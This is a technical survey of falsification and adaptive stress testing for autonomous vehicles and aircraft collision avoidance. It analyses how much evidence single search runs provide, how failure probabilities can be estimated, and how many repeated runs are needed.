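The deep Q-network's runs also varied less on the left turn than on the other two routes. Random search found more collisions there, but an engineer who saw only the deep Q-network's left-turn runs might take their closer agreement as a good sign.

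### Success rates in falsification tests

Other falsification studies usually stop a run at its first violation and report the share of runs that found one. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for nine requirements on a simulated automatic transmission. They ran each solver 20 times per requirement, with at most 200 simulations per run.

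One of Akazaki and colleagues' two learning solvers, A3C, found a violation in 65 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the requirement. At a 65 percent success rate, about 46 percent of pairs of independent runs would include one that finds a violation and one that doesn't. The other solver, DDQN, succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs on seven requirements, but in only 5 and 10 percent on the remaining two. Akazaki and colleagues explain that DDQN tends to choose extreme inputs, which don't violate those two. On the worse one, the cross-entropy method, a sampling method they used as a baseline, found a violation in 17 of 20 runs. DDQN found none in 19 of 20, so rerunning it with new seeds would mostly have missed the violation again.

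These rates are probably somewhat too high because Akazaki and colleagues tried up to three time steps for each solver and reported the best result. If all three time steps had a true success rate of 75 percent, the best of three samples of 20 runs would average about 83 percent. They applied the same selection to the baselines, so the comparison between solvers is less affected.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compares four falsification methods, with 30 trials per method and system. Each method found no violation on at least one system where another method found one.

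The largest regular comparison is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify models of physical systems. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists six tools, none of which used deep reinforcement learning. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes a new entrant, CRLFal, that did. Each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs that caused violations. The organizers then check these inputs with a separate program if it supports the model.

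CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per run. It found violations in all ten runs for 15 of the 16 requirements for the automatic transmission and a line of five cars. For the remaining requirement, on the gap between the last two cars, it found violations in eight of ten runs. Random search, with up to 1,500 simulations per run, found no violation of that requirement or of the transmission's speed limit in any of its ten runs.

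This is much better than the driving results, though the models are simpler and the teams choose their own settings. Ten runs is also a small sample. A solver with a 75 percent chance of succeeding in each run would still succeed in all ten about 6 percent of the time.

### Stuck or out of time

The competition results also include how many simulations the successful runs needed, which helps explain the unsuccessful ones. On the requirement that CRLFal missed in two of its ten runs, the eight successful runs took 44 simulations on average. If each simulation had the same chance of success, a solver about this fast would use all 100 simulations without succeeding in roughly two runs out of ten, so the two failed runs might have succeeded with a larger budget.

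ForeSee, another entrant, uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which part of a requirement to try to violate and a separate optimizer to choose the inputs. One requirement was that engine speed stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for the first ten seconds. ForeSee found a violation in seven of ten runs, with a median of 25 simulations and a mean of 52.

If every simulation in every run had the same chance of finding a violation, a run that used all 1,500 simulations would fail less than once in a trillion times. So the three runs either stopped early or got stuck in a region without violations. Getting stuck seems more likely, and the optimizer is probably the cause, since this requirement has only one part for the tree search to choose. Random search violated the same requirement in all ten runs, after an average of 19 simulations.

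The published averages don't show how often runs fail. Khandait and colleagues leave unsuccessful runs out of the mean. If each of ForeSee's three failures counted as 1,500 simulations, its mean would rise from 52 to 487. Akazaki and colleagues count an unsuccessful run as 200 simulations, the full limit, but they report the median, which barely changes if a quarter of the runs fail. On one requirement, A3C has a median of 44 simulations although five of its 20 runs found nothing. Readers need the success rate alongside both kinds of average.

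### Repeats in early adaptive stress testing papers

Early papers on adaptive stress testing give less information about repeats. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a policy-gradient solver on three versions of the crosswalk and published one reward for each solver on each version, with no measure of spread. They chose their batch size to limit variance but don't report its size or whether it was between runs or within them.

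They also averaged, over 100 runs, the number of simulator steps that tree search needed to find a collision, then multiplied this average by 100. They say the total represents the steps needed for confidence in the results. They did not multiply the policy-gradient figures, although that solver also makes random choices. The next table leaves out the factor of 100.

| Pedestrians | Steps per tree search run | Steps for policy gradient | Reward, tree search | Reward, policy gradient |
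|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that the policy-gradient solver needed less than 1 percent of the steps that tree search needed. With the factor of 100, this is true for the first and third versions, but in the second the solver needed 43 percent. Without the factor, it needed about a sixth as many steps as tree search in the first version, 43 times as many in the second and a sixteenth as many in the third. The counts also measure different things, since the tree search count includes only the steps up to the first collision, while the policy-gradient count covers the whole training.

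The rewards favour the policy-gradient solver in all three versions. Much of the gap comes from small sensor errors that tree search did not remove. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search rewards without these errors, the rewards rose to −71, −15 and −104. In the first version, this shrinks the gap between the solvers from 69 points to 9. With one published value per solver, we can't tell whether a 9-point gap is larger than the usual difference between two runs.

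In their 2019 paper, Koren and Kochenderfer varied the starting conditions instead of the seed. They divided the possible positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian into 32 regions and ran three solvers from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 of the 32 starting points, their older neural solver from 29 and a new recurrent one from 30. A missed collision could be due to bad luck or a difficult starting point, and only repeated runs from the same point could show which.

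The 2019 paper contains a rare lower bound on the optimality gap. Koren and Kochenderfer also trained a single general solver on the whole range of starting conditions and tested it from the same 32 points. Its best collision scored −98.85, while the best that the other three solvers found from any of those points scored −125.51. At the point where the general solver did best, all three therefore missed the best possible score by at least 26.66. It is unknown how much of that gap another seed would have closed.

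The following table collects the results for the learning and tree search solvers.

| Study and solver | Repeats | Limit per run | Result | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haq and colleagues, MORLOT | 10 | 4 hours | 2.4 to 3.1 of 6 requirements violated on average, by route | Successful runs per requirement |
| Giamattei and colleagues, MORLOT | 20 | 4 hours | 2 to 4 of 6 requirements violated in each run | Standard deviation of area, 0.12 to 0.22 |
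| Giamattei and colleagues, deep Q-network | 20 | 4 hours | More collisions than random search on two of three routes | Standard deviation of area, 0.15 to 0.32 |
| Akazaki and colleagues, A3C | 20 | 200 simulations | Success in 65 to 100% of runs | None beyond success rate |
| Akazaki and colleagues, DDQN | 20 | 200 simulations | Success in 5 to 100% of runs | None beyond success rate |
| Khandait and colleagues, CRLFal | 10 | 100 simulations | Success in 80 to 100% of runs | Mean and median of successful runs |
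| Koren and colleagues, policy gradient | None reported | 0.8 to 1 million steps | Collision in all three versions | None |
| Koren and Kochenderfer, two neural solvers | One run from each of 32 starts | Not comparable | Collision from 29 and 30 starts | Across starting points only |

### Do separate runs find the same failures?

None of the studies in the table reports how much the failures found in one run overlap with those found in another. An engineer needs this information to judge whether a second run is likely to find new failures.

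For MORLOT, we can partly work out from the original results how much the failures found by different runs overlap, if we treat each violated requirement as one kind of failure. On the right turn, seven of the ten runs broke a traffic rule, so both runs broke one in 21 of the 45 possible pairs. Adding up such pairs for all six requirements and dividing by 45 gives the average number of kinds of failure that two runs share.

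| Route | Kinds found by one run | Shared by two runs | Found by two runs together | Found by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Left turn | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Right turn | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 |

The first three columns of numbers are averages. A second run added about 0.3 kinds of failure on the left turn and 0.8 on the right turn, where it raised the total by a third. These figures come from a solver that behaved much like random search. Runs of a solver that learns could overlap less if each settles on a different failure, or more if the reward leads them all to the same one.

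Grouping failures by the requirement they violate can also put different kinds of failure together. Giamattei and colleagues mapped the path of the car in front for every collision in the 20 runs and found two main patterns. In the more common one, the car hits an obstacle and its tail blocks TransFuser's lane. In the other, it brakes and stops partly in that lane. Because the maps combine all the runs, they don't show whether a typical run found both patterns or only one.

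Teams in the competition already submit the violating input from every successful run. Anyone with those files and a rule for deciding when two inputs cause the same kind of failure could measure the overlap between runs without running another search. But each run stops at its first violation, so this would only compare first failures.

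## What a single run can and cannot show

If a single run returns a trajectory that ends in a collision, that is good evidence that a failure exists. It is much weaker evidence about whether a more likely failure exists, how safe the system under test is, or how it compares with another version.

### A failure exists

If a run returns a trajectory that ends in a failure, the system can fail in that simulator. The engineer can check this result directly, whether the search got stuck in a local optimum or was lucky. For example, Lee and colleagues' solver returns the sequence of seeds that led to a near-collision, and feeding that sequence back into the simulator reproduces the near-collision.

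Replaying a failure is a less conclusive check when repeats can differ, as with the mobile robot in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. The failure may still be real if one replay doesn't reproduce it, and a single replay that does reproduce it shows only that the failure is possible.

A single example can be very useful, even if it is unlikely. Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near-collisions in 25. In some of these, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate to follow, so they converged without separating vertically. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, one climbing and the other descending. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level and lets them pass, but here all three got conflicting messages. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on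 it.

Other failures depend on what the simulator leaves out. In some two-aircraft encounters, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues believe this is even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get a traffic alert well before any instruction to manoeuvre and the simulator doesn't model the alert's effect.

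Whether a simulated failure also happens in reality is a separate question. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested this with a real self-driving car on a track in California and a detailed digital copy of the track. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian, who hesitated partway, crossed the road. In simulation, the researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

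Two cases that were unsafe in simulation were run on a track eight times in total. Five of those runs (62.5 percent) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. With so few runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 24 to 91 percent, even if we treat the runs as independent. The rate could also be lower for adaptive stress testing, because the collisions it finds often only just happen, and a small difference between simulated and real braking could prevent them.

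Some checks are cheaper than a track test. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021), Kim, Shenoy and colleagues search recorded driving data for situations that match the simulated one and test whether the failure persists with real sensor data. This helps identify failures that come only from artificial sensor images.

Another option is to repeat the scenario in a more detailed simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulators, one simple and one detailed. In one set-up, the driving software receives the exact positions of obstacles in the simple simulator but has to work them out from laser measurements in the detailed one. A scenario can fail in either simulator and pass in the other, so the paper compares search methods by the number of failures that the detailed simulator confirms.

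### No other failure is likelier

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer value finding the most likely failure because its likelihood bounds that of all other failures, but they warn that the method can converge on a local optimum and needs accurate models.

Let $p^*$ be the highest likelihood of any failure and $\hat p$ the likelihood of the failure that a run returned. The returned failure is one of the candidates for the maximum, so

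$$\hat p \le p^*.$$

A single run gives a lower bound on $p^*$, the likelihood of the most likely failure, because the failure it returns has likelihood $\hat p \le p^*$. To conclude that no failure is likelier than the returned one, we would also need $p^* \le \hat p$, which holds only if the run found the global optimum. The run alone gives no upper bound on $p^*$, so establishing one requires a certificate.

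Suppose a system must have no failure with a likelihood above some limit. If a run returns a failure above the limit, the system doesn't meet the requirement. If the returned failure is below the limit, the system may still not meet the requirement, because the run could have missed a more likely failure.

An engineer can test the stronger claim by trying to improve on the returned failure. In the crosswalk example, this means moving each of the 300 numbers a little towards its expected value, one at a time, and checking whether the car still hits the pedestrian. If it does, the new collision is more likely than the returned one, and the claim is false. Each pass takes only 300 simulations. This test would probably have disproved the claim for some of the results in the easy crosswalk scenario, where most of the gap seems to have come from unnecessary noise. But a failure that passes the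 test may still be only a local optimum.

Likelihoods are also hard to compare when failures happen at different times. Lee and colleagues report one near-collision after 36 seconds with a probability density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, and another, from a different starting position, after 48 seconds with a density of 6.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. The second looks 12 times as likely. But the simulation advances in one-second steps, so the second density is a product of about 12 more factors than the first. If each factor includes the density of a turn rate, switching from degrees per second to degrees per minute makes each factor 60 times smaller. The second density then shrinks by an extra factor of about 60<sup>12</sup>, and the first near-collision looks about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely as the second. Dividing the density at each step by the highest density possible at that step removes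 this dependence on units, because the units cancel.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023) argue in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the density of a single failure isn't meaningful in either absolute or relative terms. That seems too strong when comparing two trajectories with the same start and number of steps, because changing the units doesn't affect the ratio of their densities.

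The ranking also depends on the disturbance model. Suppose one collision requires a pedestrian acceleration two standard deviations from its mean, and another requires a sensor error three standard deviations from its mean. Under the model, the first is more likely. But if the standard deviation of real sensor errors is twice what the model assumes, the second requires an error of only 1.5 standard deviations and is actually more likely. Even a perfect search using this model would then return the first collision instead of the second.

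### Nothing was found

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters and couldn't tell whether the other 82 contained any. Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which a near-collision is reachable, and $d$ the probability that one search finds one that is reachable. The expected share of successful searches is $qd$, so the result fits any combination with $qd = 0.18$.

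| Chance that a search finds an existing near-collision | Encounters that contain one | Missed by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 36 | 18 |
| 30% | 60 | 42 |
| 18% | 100 | 82 |

With only one search per encounter, the 18 successes fit every row equally well. In Lee and colleagues' separate test with different time limits, the tree search found more near-collisions when it had more time, which suggests that searches do miss some.

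The 18 percent isn't an accident rate either. Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from a distribution of realistic encounters likely to lead to a near-collision, and the solver then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one.

Ordinary random simulation does support a conclusion when nothing fails. If $n$ independent simulations contain no failure, then with 95 percent confidence the failure probability is below

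$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 2,000 simulations, this limit is about 1 in 670. That isn't very reassuring for a system like ACAS X, which had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700 encounters in one large set, but the bound is valid for the conditions the engineer simulated.

A tree search that finds no failures in 2,000 simulations gives no upper bound on the failure probability, because each simulation depends on the earlier ones and most of them may have covered one part of the space. The search was probably more likely to find a failure than random simulation, but we can't say how much more likely without knowing $d$. Lipkis and Agogino suggest adding a separate set of random simulations, which gives an upper bound even if none of them fails.

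A clean result also applies only to the simulator. In track tests by Fremont and colleagues, 93.3 percent of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, so about one in 15 was not. When a simple and a detailed simulator disagree, Sorokin and colleagues consider it more serious if only the detailed one shows a failure, because an engineer who used only the simple one would miss it. A failure that appears only in the simple simulator wastes time but doesn't hide a danger.

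### One version is safer than another

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the collision avoidance system it was designed to replace. Their method, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two simulations in parallel with the same seeds, one for each system. The solver earns a reward when ACAS X has a near-collision and loses the same amount when TCAS does, so it searches for situations that only ACAS X fails to handle.

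They ran the comparison in both directions, with 2,700 encounters each way and 3,000 iterations per encounter. For each encounter, they kept the ten highest-scoring trajectories.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Trajectories kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Trajectories with a near-collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters these came from | 10 | 22 |

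Lee and colleagues point out that the search found 39 percent more near-collisions for TCAS, and they find it reassuring that this agrees with studies that used random simulation. But trajectories from the same encounter come from the same search and may be almost identical. They aren't independent evidence, so it is better to count encounters than trajectories.

A sign test shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose the two systems are equally safe and the search works equally well on both. Each of the 32 encounters with a near-collision is then equally likely to be in either column, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22, in either direction, is

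$$2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{32}{k}\frac{1}{2^{32}} \approx 0.05.$$

So two equally safe systems would produce a difference this large about once in 20 comparisons. This is borderline evidence that the systems differ. (The same test on the 28 and 39 trajectories gives about 0.22, but it wrongly treats them as independent.)

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, which is plausible because Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions at random and built a new search tree for each one. They don't say whether both tests used the same 2,700 starting positions. If they did, some encounters could be in both columns, and the calculation should leave those out. With four such encounters, the split would be 6 to 18 and the probability about 0.02.

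The assumption would fail badly for a neural solver trained once for all starting positions, because all 2,700 results would then depend on a single training run. Suppose training gets stuck in half of all runs, and a solver from a stuck run finds hardly any failures. If an engineer trains one solver for each of two equally safe versions, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two runs gets stuck. The solvers might then find failures in 200 encounters for one version and 3 for the other. Under a sign test, this would look like overwhelming evidence that one version is safer, although the whole difference came from luck in training.

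The search may also work better on one system than on the other. For example, suppose ACAS X and TCAS each had 40 encounters with a failure of the kind the search was looking for. If the search found 25 percent of them for ACAS X and 55 percent for TCAS, the expected counts would be 10 and 22, as observed. This could happen if the distance between the aircraft were a better guide to TCAS's failures than to ACAS X's. A sign test can't distinguish this from a real difference in safety, and running more encounters wouldn't help.

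In this case there is independent evidence from researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who had compared the same versions of both systems on large sets of simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Number of encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
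| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

If every encounter counts equally, the first row corresponds to about 1,300 near-collisions for TCAS and 1,040 for ACAS X, a difference far too large to be due to chance. These simulations also measure how much safer ACAS X is, which the search counts can't do.

The search is more useful for showing where the new system, ACAS X, is worse than TCAS. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X, which is designed to warn later to avoid unnecessary alerts, warned its pilot too late to prevent a near-collision. TCAS warned both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart.

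A simpler comparison is to find failures in the old version and replay them on the new one, but this favours the new version. Suppose each version fails on 1 percent of all disturbance lists, with no overlap. The new version would then pass every test that made the old one fail. Replaying the new version's failures on the old one would favour the old version in the same way.

### The probability of failure

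Lee and colleagues call a density such as 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> an unnormalized measure of likelihood. It isn't a probability, and even an uneventful trajectory has a tiny density if it consists of many numbers. If each of the 300 numbers in the crosswalk example had a standard normal distribution, the most likely trajectory would have a density of about 2 × 10<sup>−120</sup>.

Lipkis and Agogino write that adaptive stress testing "cannot generate valid failure probabilities", and warn that people can easily mistake trajectory densities for evidence of an exceptionally low risk. The probability of a kind of failure is the density added up over all its trajectories, so a kind with a lower peak density can be more probable. For example, suppose a system with one standard normal disturbance fails between 2.00 and 2.01 and at any value below −2.5. The most likely failure is at 2.00, where the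 density is about three times as high as at −2.5. But the narrow range has a probability of 0.05 percent, while the values below −2.5 have a probability of 0.62 percent, about 12 times as much.

Importance sampling can turn a search into a probability estimate. The engineer draws trajectories from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, and then weights each failure to correct for this:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

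Here $p$ is the original disturbance distribution, and $f(x_i)$ is 1 if trajectory $x_i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. If $q$ makes a crash 1,000 times as likely as it is under $p$, the crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average even if the search policy isn't optimal, as long as $q$ gives a positive density to every failure that is possible under $p$.

Feng, Sun and colleagues used this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) to test a simulated self-driving car on a highway. They trained a neural network to decide how often the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make an aggressive manoeuvre. The rest of the time, that vehicle follows ordinary driving behaviour, so every manoeuvre possible in ordinary traffic is still possible in the test.

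The car crashed in 0.321 percent of these tests, compared with 0.0000158 percent in simulated ordinary traffic, so the raw crash rate overstated the risk by a factor of about 20,000. Feng and colleagues found that, after weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The ordinary rate implies only about 37 crashes in 234 million tests, which gives a standard error of about 16 percent. The comparison would therefore reveal a large error, but not that the tests had missed a kind of crash that made up 5 percent of the total.

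A solver can get better at causing crashes while its estimate of their probability gets worse. In one variant, Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own current policy. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers explain that the network's own policy is far from ideal for collecting data for this task. Using a fixed policy instead solved the problem.

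The condition on $q$ guarantees a correct average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. The system in the earlier example fails at −2 or below and at 3 or above. If a run has found only the failure at 3, an engineer might draw 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred there. This distribution has a positive density everywhere, so it meets the condition. But the chance that a draw is −2 or less is about 3 in 10 million, so 99.7 percent of such experiments will contain no such value. Those experiments will underestimate the probability of failure 18-fold, with an apparent error of only about 2 percent.

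In the other 0.3 percent of experiments, a single draw at −2 would get a weight of about 36,000 and push the estimate above 3, which is impossible for a probability. The average over all experiments is correct because it includes these rare overestimates.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. If the sampling distribution is centred on one failure region and misses another, the estimate settles near the probability of the first region alone, and with high probability its apparent error is acceptable.

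They also demonstrated it on a problem with two variables and two failure regions, using 30,000 samples. The cross-entropy method, which adjusts its sampling distribution towards the failures it finds, found only one region when they restricted it to a single bell-shaped distribution. Its estimates were about 50 percent too low, yet in most cases the apparent error was below 5 percent. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low. The cross-entropy method performed well with two bell-shaped distributions, but an engineer doesn't usually know in advance how many are needed.

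Lipkis and Agogino report that solvers that have learned only part of the problem consistently underestimate the probability of failure. In their main example, random gusts push a landing aircraft sideways, and it fails if it ends up too far to the left or right of the runway's centre line. The true probability of failure is 4.0 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. After training a neural solver and simulating 10 million further landings, they estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, which is 19 percent too low. The standard error is 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, so this shortfall could easily be chance. The estimate alone also can't show whether the solver covered both sides, because an estimate based on only one side would average 2.0 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, less than one standard error below the published figure.

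Arief and colleagues' method avoids undetected underestimates by calculating an upper bound on the failure probability. It assumes that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, any more extreme set does too. Each safe simulation therefore rules out failures for every less extreme set. Any failures must lie in the remaining region, so its probability is at least the true failure probability. In their two-variable test, the upper bound was always above the true value.

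This assumption is reasonable for a car following another, since harder braking by the car in front usually makes a crash more likely. It fails at the crosswalk, where a pedestrian who walks a little faster may get hit while one who runs gets across in time.

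## How many runs to make and how to combine them

Every extra run uses a full search budget, so an engineer has to decide how many are enough. The same question comes up in data clustering, where algorithms also stop at local optima. In *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, de Amorim (2026) criticizes clustering researchers for choosing the number of restarts arbitrarily and then using the same number for easy and hard data. He cites a benchmark in which 100 repeats of a standard clustering method cut the share of wrong clusters from about 15 to 6 percent, though the benefit depended heavily on the data.

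### The chance of missing a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that one run returns a given kind of failure. A single run misses it with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all $n$ runs miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To keep this below a chosen limit $\alpha$, we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding the failure. *On Local Optimizers of Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization* (2019) uses the same expression for the chance that $n$ independent local searches all miss the global optimum.

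| Chance that one run finds it | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Finding several kinds of failure takes more runs than finding one. If there are four kinds and each run has a 5 percent chance of returning each of them, the chance of having found all four after 59 runs is only about 82 percent. The chance of missing at least one after $n$ runs is at most $4(1-p)^n$, where $p = 0.05$ is the chance that a run returns a given kind. This bound falls below 5 percent at 86 runs.

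The engineer doesn't know $p$ beforehand but can use the runs to put bounds on it. If 20 runs all miss a certain kind of failure, solving $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$ gives a 95 percent upper limit on $p$ of 0.14. With a larger $p$, 20 misses in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The true value could be anywhere below the limit, including zero. The range is also wide after a single success. For the traffic-rule violation that one of 20 MORLOT runs found, the 95 percent interval for $p$ is 0.001 to 0.25.

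All these values of $p$ describe the search, not how often the system fails in use, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example with failures at −2 and 3, a misleading distance heuristic sent 84 percent of runs to the failure at 3. If the disturbance follows the assumed normal distribution, values of 3 or more account for less than 6 percent of failures in use. Ranking the two failures by how many runs returned them would therefore put the less likely one first.

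The value of $p$ also depends on the solver, its budget, and its settings. DDQN violated the transmission requirement in only 5 percent of runs, so it would take 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. The cross-entropy method, which had an 85 percent success rate on the same requirement, would take two. Changing the solver can therefore be a much better use of the budget than adding seeds.

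### Estimating what the runs have missed

The formula for misses applies to a kind of failure the engineer already has in mind. It is often more useful to know the chance that the next run will find a kind nobody has seen yet.

Good–Turing estimation gives this number from the runs alone. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that exactly one run returned, the estimate is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

In a set of ten runs, a given run adds a new kind of failure only if none of the other nine found the same kind. The share of runs for which this is true estimates the chance that a tenth run adds a new kind after nine others, which is nearly the same as the chance that an eleventh run adds one after ten.

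Suppose ten runs return four kinds, with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two kinds appeared only once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20 percent. De Amorim warns that the estimate is noisy with so few runs. Counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give 30 percent, and counts of 4, 2, 2 and 2 would give zero, although ten runs are hardly enough to rule out further kinds.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, took a Bayesian approach in the 1980s. They start local searches from random points and record which local optimum each one reaches. Before the first search, they treat every number of optima as equally likely, and for any given number, every division of the space into basins as equally likely. If $n$ searches have reached $w$ different optima, the expected total number of optima is

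$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

and the expected share of the space that belongs to basins not yet found simplifies to

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For ten runs and four outcomes, the first formula gives 4 × 9 / 4 = 9 optima and the second gives 20/90, or 22 percent. Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the starting points can follow any distribution, not just a uniform one. For a validation search, we can therefore read the 22 percent as the share of seeds that would lead to a new outcome.

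The expected number of optima is nine, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5. There is a 50 percent chance of seven or fewer optima, a 25 percent chance of more than ten, and about a 10 percent chance that the four known outcomes are the only ones. The basin estimate is usually more useful to an engineer, because a large number of undiscovered optima matters less if hardly any runs would reach them.

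Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn these results into rules for stopping. One is to stop when the expected number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number already found. Setting the expected number to $w + 0.5$ gives

$$n = 2w^2 + 3w + 2,$$

which is 46 runs for four outcomes and 92 for six. Another rule weighs the cost of a run against the value of a discovery. If finding one more kind is worth 20 runs to the engineer, another run pays for itself as long as its chance of finding one exceeds 1/20. With four outcomes, that chance drops below 5 percent at 21 runs, provided no fifth outcome appears in the meantime.

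In tests of four stopping rules on seven standard functions with two to ten local minima, finding each new minimum required roughly doubling the total number of searches. On the function with ten minima, only the most cautious rule ran long enough to find the last one, and it then ran for about twice as long as necessary.

A later application shows how the rounding rule can fail. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) looks for the energy minima where a foreign atom can settle in a crystal. In a case with six minima, the rule requires 92 searches, but about a third of the random-sampling trials would still have missed at least one minimum. A single minimum reached by 1.2 percent of searches is enough to explain this, since $0.988^{92}$ is about 0.33. The prior treats all divisions into basins as equally likely, so the rule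 can stop too soon when one basin is very small.

### When these estimates apply

Both estimates require the runs to be independent and each outcome to have the same probability in every run. Each run needs a fresh start and its own seed. Starting the second run from the network trained in the first violates these conditions, as does changing the reward after looking at the first five results. If the reward changes, the engineer can treat the later runs as a new sample and restart the count.

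Both also assume that each run has one outcome, and "no failure" counts as one of the $w$ outcomes. If runs that found no failure were left out, the remaining share would refer only to runs that found one.

If a run can return several kinds, the Good–Turing formula estimates the average number of new kinds in the next run, not the chance of finding at least one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the difference with an imaginary program. Test inputs usually follow short paths through it, but the 100th input enters a rarely visited part and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore use the proportion of tests that reached at least one piece of code no other test reached. That estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

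In the original MORLOT test on the straight route, one of the ten runs violated a requirement that no other run violated, so by this count the estimated chance that an eleventh run would violate a new one is 10 percent. The only requirement that none of the ten runs had violated was the one against hitting static objects. None of the 20 later MORLOT runs on that route hit one either, but if the true chance were 10 percent per run, 20 runs without such a collision would still happen about one time in eight. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether the estimate was right or much too high.

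The grouping rule also has to stay fixed. Suppose one of the four outcomes is a pedestrian darting forward, and the engineer decides to count darting from the left and from the right as separate outcomes. If both occurred, the same ten runs now contain five outcomes, the expected number of optima rises from 9 to 15, and the unseen share rises from 22 to 33 percent. Merging two of the original outcomes would instead lower the unseen share to 13 percent. An engineer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore make the search look more or less complete without doing any more runs.

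### Why simulations within a run don't count as runs

The simulations in a search aren't independent, because the solver chooses each one based on earlier ones. A search of 50,000 simulations is therefore not necessarily a larger sample than ten runs.

Software testers have studied this problem in fuzz testing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzz testing like a wildlife survey, in which each input is a sample and each part of the program it reaches is a species. The chance that the next input reaches a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new bug. *STADS* compares the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of reaching a new species with simpler estimates, such as one divided by the number of inputs needed for the latest discovery, and finds the simpler ones unreliable.

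The sampling model fits a fuzzer that draws all its inputs from a fixed distribution. Many popular fuzzers instead keep the inputs that reached new code and modify them to produce more. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that the chance of discovering a specific error then increases during the campaign. Estimators that assume a fixed distribution substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who uses them to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk.

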